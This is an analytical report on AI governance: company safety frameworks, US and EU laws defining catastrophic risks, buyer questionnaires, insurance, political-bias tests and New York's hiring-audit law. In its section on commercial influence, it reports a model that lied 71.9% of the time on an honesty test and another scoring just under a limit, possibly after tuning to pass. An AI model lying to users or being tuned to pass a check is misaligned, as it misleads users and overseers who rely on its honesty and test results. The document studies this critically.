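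Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the pause rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. But two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. If a test result can stop a company's main product, the people interpreting an unclear result are under commercial pressure even when nobody tells them what to find.

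### The study behind the July 2026 headlines

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used company documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near specified danger levels.

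Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several panel members share its concerns. These views could affect the grades, which are matters of judgment. They matter less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. The index can't show whether the companies became less careful in practice, since it relies mainly on what they publish.

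One reviewer complained that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen." This is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which publishes its five conditions for choosing risks, though it doesn't show how each risk scored against them.

### How the laws define the risks

| Text | Risks it names | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, final version, July 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No fixed number |
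| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and certain crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model that evades control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage |

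The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they are meeting those duties. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had cut the list to four and moved discrimination to a set of risks that developers could choose to consider. METR's sample framework, based on that draft, lists the same four risks as the final Code.

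Developers that sign the Code must always assess those four risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). They must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination and the environment. The European list is therefore open-ended in principle, but each developer decides whether its own model poses any other risk serious enough to add.

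SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident." The list of risks is closed, because the incident must also involve one of the kinds of conduct in the table. Late amendments excluded information already public in much the same form, losses in share value, and lawful activity by the federal government.

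The 10,000 deaths in the earlier example would not count under SB 53, because no single incident would kill more than 50 people. A hiring system that wrongly rejected a million applicants would not count either, because it would not physically injure anyone or damage property. SB 53 directly covers none of the ten things someone might want to know about the bank's chatbot, unless a leak or a fraud grew into a billion-dollar theft that the model carried out itself.

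The RAISE Act's original definition of "critical harm" covered "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people." Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that modeled it largely on California's law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks." SB 315 also requires a yearly outside audit, but only of compliance with these duties, so the audit is unlikely to cover harms that aren't catastrophic risks.

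### Lobbying over the lists

The companies influenced these laws partly by writing their frameworks first. Gallagher argues that legislators had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed, so they gave legal force to frameworks whose contents the companies largely decide. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI's five conditions, for example, draw partly on Meta's framework. The lists' similarity is therefore only weak evidence that several groups independently identified the worst risks.

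In Europe, independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, reported in 2025 that model developers had their own workshops with the drafters while civil society groups had much less access. Reporters Without Borders left the talks in March 2025 because the third draft did not deal with threats to reliable news. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also objected that the draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. The people who wanted a longer list clearly lost, though better access for companies doesn't prove that the companies asked the drafters to drop discrimination.

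OpenAI asked California's governor in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with the federal government. The European option would have given OpenAI a longer list of risks than SB 53 does, so the company seems to have been more worried about duplicate rules than about any particular risk. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the law require developers to test for four risks and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four as biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Three of them match thresholds in Anthropic's own policy, and manipulation isn't among the four.

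Some nonprofits also wanted a law about catastrophes. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group whose founder was one of the seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, co-sponsored SB 53. Civil society was therefore divided. Groups focused on extreme risks got much of what they wanted, while those focused on discrimination and the press got much less.

### What changed once a law named a risk

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation offers the clearest comparison between company and legal risk lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list in April 2025, when the European Code was still a draft. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the Code. This document includes harmful manipulation as one of four risks but sets levels of danger only for the other three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory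 and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

That may be right for influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on the campaigns it has disrupted. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun and can't show in advance that a new model is much more manipulative than the last. The Code changed what OpenAI's documents mention, but the document itself doesn't commit OpenAI to testing for manipulation before release. This is close to what the theory of symbolic compliance predicts.

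The new document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. Like SB 53, it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Some of the new document's wording on loss of control closely follows the California law.

Anthropic's documents show a similar pattern. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It described a framework with levels for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, whereas its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic had tested its models' hacking abilities before the law existed, so SB 53 probably prompted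 the formal levels but not the tests. Neither Anthropic's summary nor SB 53 mentions manipulation.

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its main framework two months after the EU published the final Code. It presented the addition as a result of its own research and had apparently developed new tests, so the change went beyond the framework's wording. The company has not written a separate compliance document, as a GovAI researcher notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A company with a single document has to list legally named risks alongside those it chose itself, which may partly explain why Google DeepMind differs from OpenAI.

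Mistral, a French company, signed the Code, but the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Mistral had not published a safety framework. Three companies' documents are too few to separate the effect of a law from that of other developments in the same year, including the lawsuits over ChatGPT and the spread of more capable models.

### Commercial interest or severity

Sales alone do not explain which risks the frameworks list. Customers worry about leaked data, wrong answers and offensive text, but the frameworks set no thresholds for these. They do cover biological weapons, whose victims would mostly be people who never bought anything from the developer. Testing for the listed risks requires scarce experts, and the safeguards annoy paying customers, as OpenAI's cybersecurity filters did. OpenAI's framework also requires it to halt development if a model reaches the highest danger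 level before the company has worked out adequate safeguards. All three companies also track whether AI can do AI research, which is probably the ability they most want their models to have.

Severity alone doesn't explain the lists either, because they leave out slow harms that could affect more people than a single attack. Part of the reason is that many of these harms are hard to quantify or compare. Even the Future of Life Institute, which sells no AI, concedes that its index captures little of AI-related psychosis, damage to education, or environmental damage. Energy use is easier to measure, but nobody has shown that one company's models could cause thousands of deaths through it.

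A sudden catastrophe would also be a commercial disaster for the company responsible, so the two explanations often predict the same entry. Slow harm to users' mental health would be a better test of which is right, because it could be severe while the product causing it stays profitable. All three lists and the American definitions leave it out, which fits the commercial explanation. But the nonprofits that supported SB 53 accepted the same omission, and they had no product to protect.

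The evidence for commercial influence is stronger for what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic names competition as the reason it gave up its pause commitment, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals' behavior in their rules. Companies can also interpret a threshold narrowly. According to Gallagher, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time. That could be a coincidence, but one would also expect a score just under the limit if a developer kept adjusting the model until it passed.

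## What buyers ask for

A customer can refuse to sign a contract until the developer answers a question, and a large customer may get an answer that no law requires. But customers might ask only about problems that would cost them money. The forms they use give some evidence on this, as do studies of how cities and hospitals buy AI.

### Three forms

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a questionnaire that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used it. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an alliance of health systems and technology companies, designed a model card that hospitals can ask for when they buy a tool. CHAI released the first draft for public comment (CHAI, 2024).

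AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote it and also sells insurance for agents. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the standard's 49 requirements as of January 2026.

The table sorts the main contents of each form by who benefits most.

| Who benefits | FactSheet | CHAI model card | AIUC-1 |
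|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer, from a tool that works | Purpose, accuracy, test data, best and worst conditions | Usefulness metrics, place in the clinic's workflow | Tests for invented facts |
| The buyer, from lower legal and security risk | Data-protection certificates, local rules, control over updates | Security accreditations, regulatory approval | Data leaks, attacks, trade secrets, access rights, plans for failures |
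| Users | Accessibility, human override | Known risks, uses to avoid | Harmful or off-topic answers, notice that they are talking to an AI |
| People who neither buy nor use it | Bias, ways to report discrimination, explanations for people affected | Fairness and safety for patients | Copyright, cyberattacks, weapons, biased answers |

Apart from the names of the vendor and the product, the FactSheet has 22 prompts. About ten concern what the tool does and how well it works. Five concern the people a city might use it on, such as residents whom a benefits system wrongly flags. The bias question mentions race, culture and socioeconomic status, so a vendor selling a chatbot to a city would have reason to test how well the chatbot serves speakers of different dialects, one of the tests that a bank had little commercial reason to order.

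Of the 49 requirements in AIUC-1, 35 deal with privacy, security, reliability and accountability, which mostly protect the company running the agent and its customers. Another 12 deal with safety and two with society. Bias appears only in a list of harmful outputs that also includes angry responses and offensive content. Companies must also guard against any further risks they have defined for themselves, which could include unequal service to dialect speakers if the company identifies it as a risk.

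The backgrounds of the people who wrote these forms may explain some of the differences. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) credits AIUC-1 to a group of more than 100 corporate security chiefs, with technical help from Cisco, MITRE, Stanford and Anthropic. Security chiefs would probably write many security requirements even if they weren't concerned about sales. CHAI's draft names 19 contributors, of whom eight worked for technology companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Aidoc, seven for hospitals or research centers, and four for CHAI itself. None is listed with a patients' group. According to CHAI's *Who we are*, industry makes up 75% of its membership. The companies that fill in the card therefore helped write it, but it still gives fairness as much space as usefulness.

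None of the three forms has a question about data workers' pay, electricity use or emotional dependence. Two of them cover bias in some detail, although a biased decision about a resident or a patient is a harm to outsiders, as are the first two omitted topics. One likely reason for the difference is that a city has to answer to its residents at elections and patients can sue a hospital, but neither institution has to answer to someone in another country who labeled the training data.

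### Scores, pass marks and paperwork

The FactSheet has no scores and no minimum standard. Vendors write what they like in each box, and the coalition's own review mostly checks that the form is complete. The CHAI card requires numbers but sets no pass mark. The developer chooses a metric each for usefulness, fairness and safety, explains the goal of each metric and interprets the results. The developer must also say whether the test data came from the same population as the training data, which helps a hospital judge whether the results will hold for its own patients.

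CHAI tells health-care developers to describe what they did not consider when assessing fairness, and why. Reuel and colleagues found that general-purpose models come without such statements. If health-care developers follow CHAI's instruction, hospitals will know which groups were left out of testing.

AIUC-1 is closer to pass-or-fail, since a company either gets the certificate or doesn't. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026) explains that outside auditors assess the requirements that apply, while AIUC runs technical tests, reviews the results and issues the certificate. But most requirements are to have a safeguard or run a test. For example, a company must have an outsider test its agent for invented facts at least every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* marks this as mandatory and lists a report of the results as the evidence. LatticeFlow's list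 contains no maximum rate of invented facts.

A developer's own documents can count as part of the evidence. For the two requirements on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, Aguardic, which sells software for meeting the standard, tells companies to collect their model provider's test documentation. It mentions the model cards and safety evaluations that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. GovRAMP, a nonprofit that checks the security of cloud products for American governments, suggests that public buyers request documents a vendor may already have, such as its model card, instead of a questionnaire or alongside one. This saves small vendors a lot of work, but a buyer that accepts the card instead of asking its own questions learns only what the developer chose to include.

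Cities that hold a formal tender usually score the bids. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. One employee showed how, for an earlier technology purchase, ten colleagues had rated each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications.

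Suppose a city adds fairness to such a list. The scores are invented.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 13 | 10 |
| Project plan | 13 | 10 |
| Security | 12 | 10 |
| Fairness | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 41 | 39 |

Vendor A wins despite its poor fairness score because its low price and good plan make up for it. If the city required at least 5 points for fairness, vendor B would win. If it only required each vendor to submit a document about fairness, both would qualify and vendor A would still win, by 38 points to 30.

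### What vendors write on the form

Kuehnert and colleagues rated the information in 39 completed FactSheets from 1 (minimal) to 3 (substantive). Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 FactSheets scoring 3. They did much worse on training data, where 22 scored 1. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images."

The form includes a question about current performance, but 21 of the 39 vendors gave no results. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Other vendors gave a score without describing the test, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing." Some answered a different question. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

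Some vendors had a commercial reason to complete the form, because the coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. But vendors also worried that competitors could read their answers, either in the registry or through public-records requests.

Vendors that left out performance results more likely had no good result to report, or saw no benefit in reporting one, than lacked the information or needed to protect trade secrets. A blank answer carries no automatic penalty. Vendors that build on another company's model often can't describe its training data, because the developer hasn't told them, but they can still test their own product. An accuracy figure also reveals much less about how a product works than a description of its design would.

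Buyers don't all want the same information. One city finance specialist told the researchers that the technical details didn't matter as long as the product solved the problem, while an AI program manager worried that biased training data could harm women and people of color. Even a full answer may not help if nobody at the city can interpret it. A privacy specialist interviewed by Johnson and colleagues said her department asked vendors for a performance statistic but didn't know what value would be good enough.

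The written forms may make vendors look less forthcoming than they are. Some city staff treat a vague answer as the start of a conversation, and a vendor may say more in a private meeting than on a public form. Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered with the coalition during the study, think the FactSheet is mainly useful for starting these conversations. They advise the coalition not to base any certificate of quality on the FactSheet alone.

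### Purchases that avoid the form

A questionnaire helps only if someone sends it, and Johnson and colleagues report that cities acquired most of the AI their interviewees described without a formal tender. City employees signed up for free services, accepted donated software, or bought cheap subscriptions with a government card. Cities also joined contracts that another government had negotiated. Some rules exempt small purchases from review on the assumption that a low price means a low risk. That is reasonable for pencils, but a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to its maker.

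The claim about tenders comes from interviews, so nobody knows exactly what share of purchases it applies to. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Smaller cities probably have fewer people to review a purchase.

When cities did review a product, they mostly considered cost and usual software criteria such as security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. In one purchase of a chatbot, the team never discussed the risk of false answers with the vendor. The staff seem not to have known that they should ask. Indifference to outsiders would not easily explain the omission, because false answers are a risk to the city itself. Cities that already had strong privacy or surveillance rules asked more about training data and consent.

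### Accuracy and bias in hospitals

The best data on what buyers check comes from hospitals. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for purposes such as identifying patients likely to get sicker. Of those, 79% got models from their electronic health record supplier.

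Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. At least 17% had therefore tested whether a model worked but not whether it worked equally well for different groups. This fits the idea that buyers look first at the risks they bear themselves. But bias is also harder to check, since a small hospital may treat too few patients from a minority group to get a reliable result.

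Hospitals were also more likely to run local tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems, or built their own models. A poorer hospital that buys a model may have to trust the vendor's figures, even though its patients may differ most from those in the vendor's data.

A federal brief on the following year's survey, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, reports shares of 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Some of this rise could come from differences in how the two analyses count hospitals that checked only some of their models. Neither figure measures how thorough the checks were. If the improvement is real, the law may have contributed to it. In 2024 the federal government told health-care providers that, from May 2025, they would have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools discriminate,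 so bias, which had mostly been a problem for patients, became one for hospitals too.

Regulators also helped hospitals get information from vendors. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from an innovation group at Duke University, explains that from January 2025 AI products distributed by health-record vendors had to come with 31 disclosed facts, including known risks, the makeup of the training data and measures of fairness. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* supports the same rule. A hospital too small to negotiate could therefore get the same information as a large one. In December 2025, however, the federal health department proposed removing the model-card requirement as part of a wider cut in its rules for health software.

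### What an insurer wants tested

Insurers could become important buyers of safety tests, because they pay when an AI system causes certain kinds of loss. But S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI. Fenwick, a law firm, warns that companies may also lose cover through small changes to definitions and standard wording, without an obvious exclusion. A business that loses cover has a new reason to ask its AI supplier for evidence that its system is safe.

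AIUC started selling to this market in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent failed, so they have a reason to be strict.

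Both arguments seem right, but the second applies only to harms that lead to an insurance claim. Suppose an insurer covers the bank's chatbot and makes these estimates for one year.

| | Chance that it happens | Chance of a claim if it does | Average payout | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of account data | 2% | 90% | $1,000,000 | $18,000 |
| Worse answers for dialect speakers | 50% | 0.1% | $500,000 | $250 |

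The dialect problem is 25 times as likely to occur, but the insurer would pay at most $250 to prevent it, because almost nobody affected would sue. The numbers are invented, but the pattern fits AIUC-1, which has many requirements on leaks and attacks but mentions bias only briefly. An insurer's incentives are therefore much like the buyer's. It has a reason to protect outsiders only if they can make a successful claim against the policyholder.

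AIUC acknowledges a commercial interest in outside checks. It advised financial regulators that a provider's certificate, model card or system card can't show that a bank has set up its own system safely. This is good advice, and following it would increase demand for AIUC's product.

### Political neutrality becomes a requirement

The US government, a much larger customer than any city, added its own criterion in 2025. On July 23, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favor. An agency that ends a contract because the vendor broke these principles and failed to fix the problem can charge the vendor for removing the system.

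The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, followed with detailed instructions on December 11. Agencies must get at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad answers, and a model, system or data card. They can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. The memo doesn't specify a test that a model must pass or a score it must reach. Its requirements are mostly for documents, but unlike the FactSheet's, they carry a contractual penalty.

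OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed tests of political bias between the order and the memo, but developers had started work on the subject earlier.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 23 | An earlier order by Trump calls for AI free from "ideological bias" |
| February | OpenAI's revised rules for its models tell them to take an objective point of view by default |
| April | Meta announces that Llama 4 refuses fewer political questions and leans less to one side |
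| May | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes a test of political bias |
| July 23 | The order on "woke AI" |
| October 9 | OpenAI publishes its test |
| November 13 | Anthropic publishes its test |
| December 11 | The budget office's memo |

OpenAI's test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. A language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

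In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair set the same task from opposing sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them. A grader, usually Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the depth and quality of the two answers. It also checked whether the model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic released the questions and grading method so that others could repeat the test.

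The two tests can give the same model different results. A model that encouraged angry users equally on both sides could be even-handed by Anthropic's comparison and still do badly on OpenAI's test, which counts amplifying a user's view as a fault. Neither test measures whether a model works less well for some groups of people, which is what "bias" means in the FactSheet and the CHAI card.

The December memo can't have caused tests that came out in October and November, but the July order could have influenced them. The order gave the budget office 120 days to write its instructions, and Anthropic published its test one week before that deadline. Both companies had also offered their chatbots to agencies for $1 in August, so they had federal sales to protect. But the order can't explain Anthropic's test in May or the rule OpenAI adopted in February. Anthropic doesn't mention the order in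 its announcement and dates its work on even-handedness to early 2024.

The order therefore did not introduce the criterion. Complaints from users and politicians had already given both companies a reason to publish detailed results, and the order probably strengthened it. Even the spring 2025 tests came after Trump's January order, so they may also have been a response to political pressure.

The criterion reached the system cards later in November, when Anthropic reported results from its new test in the card for Claude Opus 4.5. Federal agencies then began asking vendors for such cards under the December memo. The same document thus covered both a buyer's demand and a developer's own test, regardless of which came first.

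A powerful buyer can also discourage a test. The order treats some efforts against discrimination as a source of bias, so a vendor might worry that publishing a test of unequal treatment would offend its largest customer. This would fit what developers told Reuel and colleagues about playing down bias in the current political climate, but their accounts don't show that the order made anyone drop a test.

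### Who can insist on an answer

Buyers sometimes get developers to disclose information they would not have volunteered, or refuse to buy when developers withhold it. One American city requires a review before it buys AI. Its IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca, refused a purchase because the vendor said basic facts about its model's performance were proprietary. City policy made that answer unacceptable and gave her the authority to refuse. Demand from business customers may also help explain why companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher on the Transparency Index.

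Staff in other cities had no such authority, and many purchases went ahead after the vendor failed to meet the city's standards. Employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group or to say whether they would train models on city data. Some vendors refused to let cities turn off new AI features in software that staff already depended on. One contract limited a city to five phone calls for support. A small city often has to accept the vendor's standard terms because the vendor can easily do without its business and the city can't easily replace the software.

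Small buyers can gain some bargaining power by asking vendors the same questions, which is partly why the GovAI Coalition exists. Vendors that want to join must complete the FactSheet. Yet more than half of the 39 vendors gave no performance results, so shared questions are not enough if no buyer rejects a vendor for leaving them blank.

The evidence suggests that buyers ask about harms for which someone can hold them responsible, whether in court, at an election or through a regulator. These include harms to other people as well as the buyers' own losses. Cities ask about discrimination against residents, and many hospitals test for bias against patients. New legal duties can extend what buyers are responsible for, as the rule on discriminatory health-care tools did. The three forms contain no questions about data workers or people living near power-hungry data centers, so even a buyer that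 could insist on answers would learn nothing about these groups from the forms.

A buyer that gets no answer can test the product itself, but often only after paying for it. The cities in the study had to sign a contract before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. One city that had bought a gunshot detection system wanted to know whether it was still working well. The vendor supplied neither test results nor advice on how to get them, so city staff devised their own metrics. Some interviewees welcomed this work because it let them decide what to measure. Others thought the vendor should do it, though a vendor has little reason to report that its product has stopped working.

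## Audits and outside evaluators: who sets the scope

A buyer that can't test a product can rely on an outside audit. Auditors usually know more about testing than a city's purchasing staff, but someone has to hire them, give them data and decide which systems and criteria they examine. In New York City, the law requires one calculation in audits of automated hiring tools and leaves most other decisions to employers, software companies and auditors. Outsiders who test the most capable AI models mostly work under private contracts, which give the developer a say in nearly every part of the evaluation.

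### The calculation New York requires

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers that use certain kinds of software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

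*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain how auditors calculate impact ratios. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, giving selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex. Under a convention called the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect.

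In Local Law 144, the city chose a criterion and a metric but set no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 for women complies by publishing that number, although the employer may be breaking other laws.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33.

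The required audit does not cover age, disability or religion. It also does not test whether the tool picks good workers, so software that chose people at random would do very well. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound, because a rate based on four people is unreliable, but in practice the exclusion mostly removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

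### Employers decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. A tool whose score gets 45% of the weight isn't covered if an interview gets the other 55%, but it is covered if the employer splits that 55% between an interview (30%) and references (25%).

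Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analyzed the 46 public comments on the final draft of these rules and interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, most of them involved in audits. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the condition that a tool must "substantially assist" a decision, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition. Some members of the research team had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral, but the comments showing industry's position are public.

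In *Null Compliance*, a companion study, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant would. The students searched in the autumn of 2023, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

These numbers don't measure the share of employers that broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in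 New York.

The evidence that some employers hid results is stronger. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may have advised this. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a bad result can still comply, but only by publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

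Of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports, nine were below 0.8. Auditors believed that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. This is only their impression, and employers that post audits may have fairer tools. But one would also expect few low ratios if employers mostly published good results, and witnesses describe employers withholding results.

### What 116 published audits contain

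Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits from 31 organizations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so employers do publish some unfavorable numbers. The 53% figure is compatible with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, because each report contains many ratios. The 13 different reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each, so if the nine low ones were scattered at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

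It is harder to know what the favorable numbers mean. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, often for large numbers of them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, the tool selected s of them, and x applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

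Suppose another 25 people of unknown sex applied for the job in the first example. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall to 40/125 = 0.32 and their impact ratio to 0.64. If the tool selected all 25, the ratio would rise to 1.04. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would be 28%. Many applicants probably preferred not to state their race, so commercial motives don't easily explain the missing data.

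The choice of data is more troubling. Auditors may use invented test data when an employer has too little real data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will give every group nearly the same result, whatever the tool does to real people. The rules also let employers combine their data with data from other employers using the same tool, so readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

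*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law lets an audit exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, if it discloses this. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." Another said that some clients shared little data at first but gave full access once early results showed a problem. More data makes a result more reliable, but if clients supply it only after a bad result, it corrects only the errors that make a tool look unfair.

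Auditors often had trouble getting any data. The software vendor usually holds it, and the law places no duty on the vendor. One auditor described having to be "aggressive" with a vendor, and others said confidentiality agreements had blocked access.

The auditors also disagreed about what made them independent. The law bars them from having a financial stake in the product or the employer, but some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. Some auditors also sold advice to the companies they audited. US law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to their audit clients, out of concern that auditors will go easy on a good customer. This conflict of interest remains even if, as one interviewee thought, a close relationship leads to better audits by helping the client organize its data.

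### A regulator that found one problem

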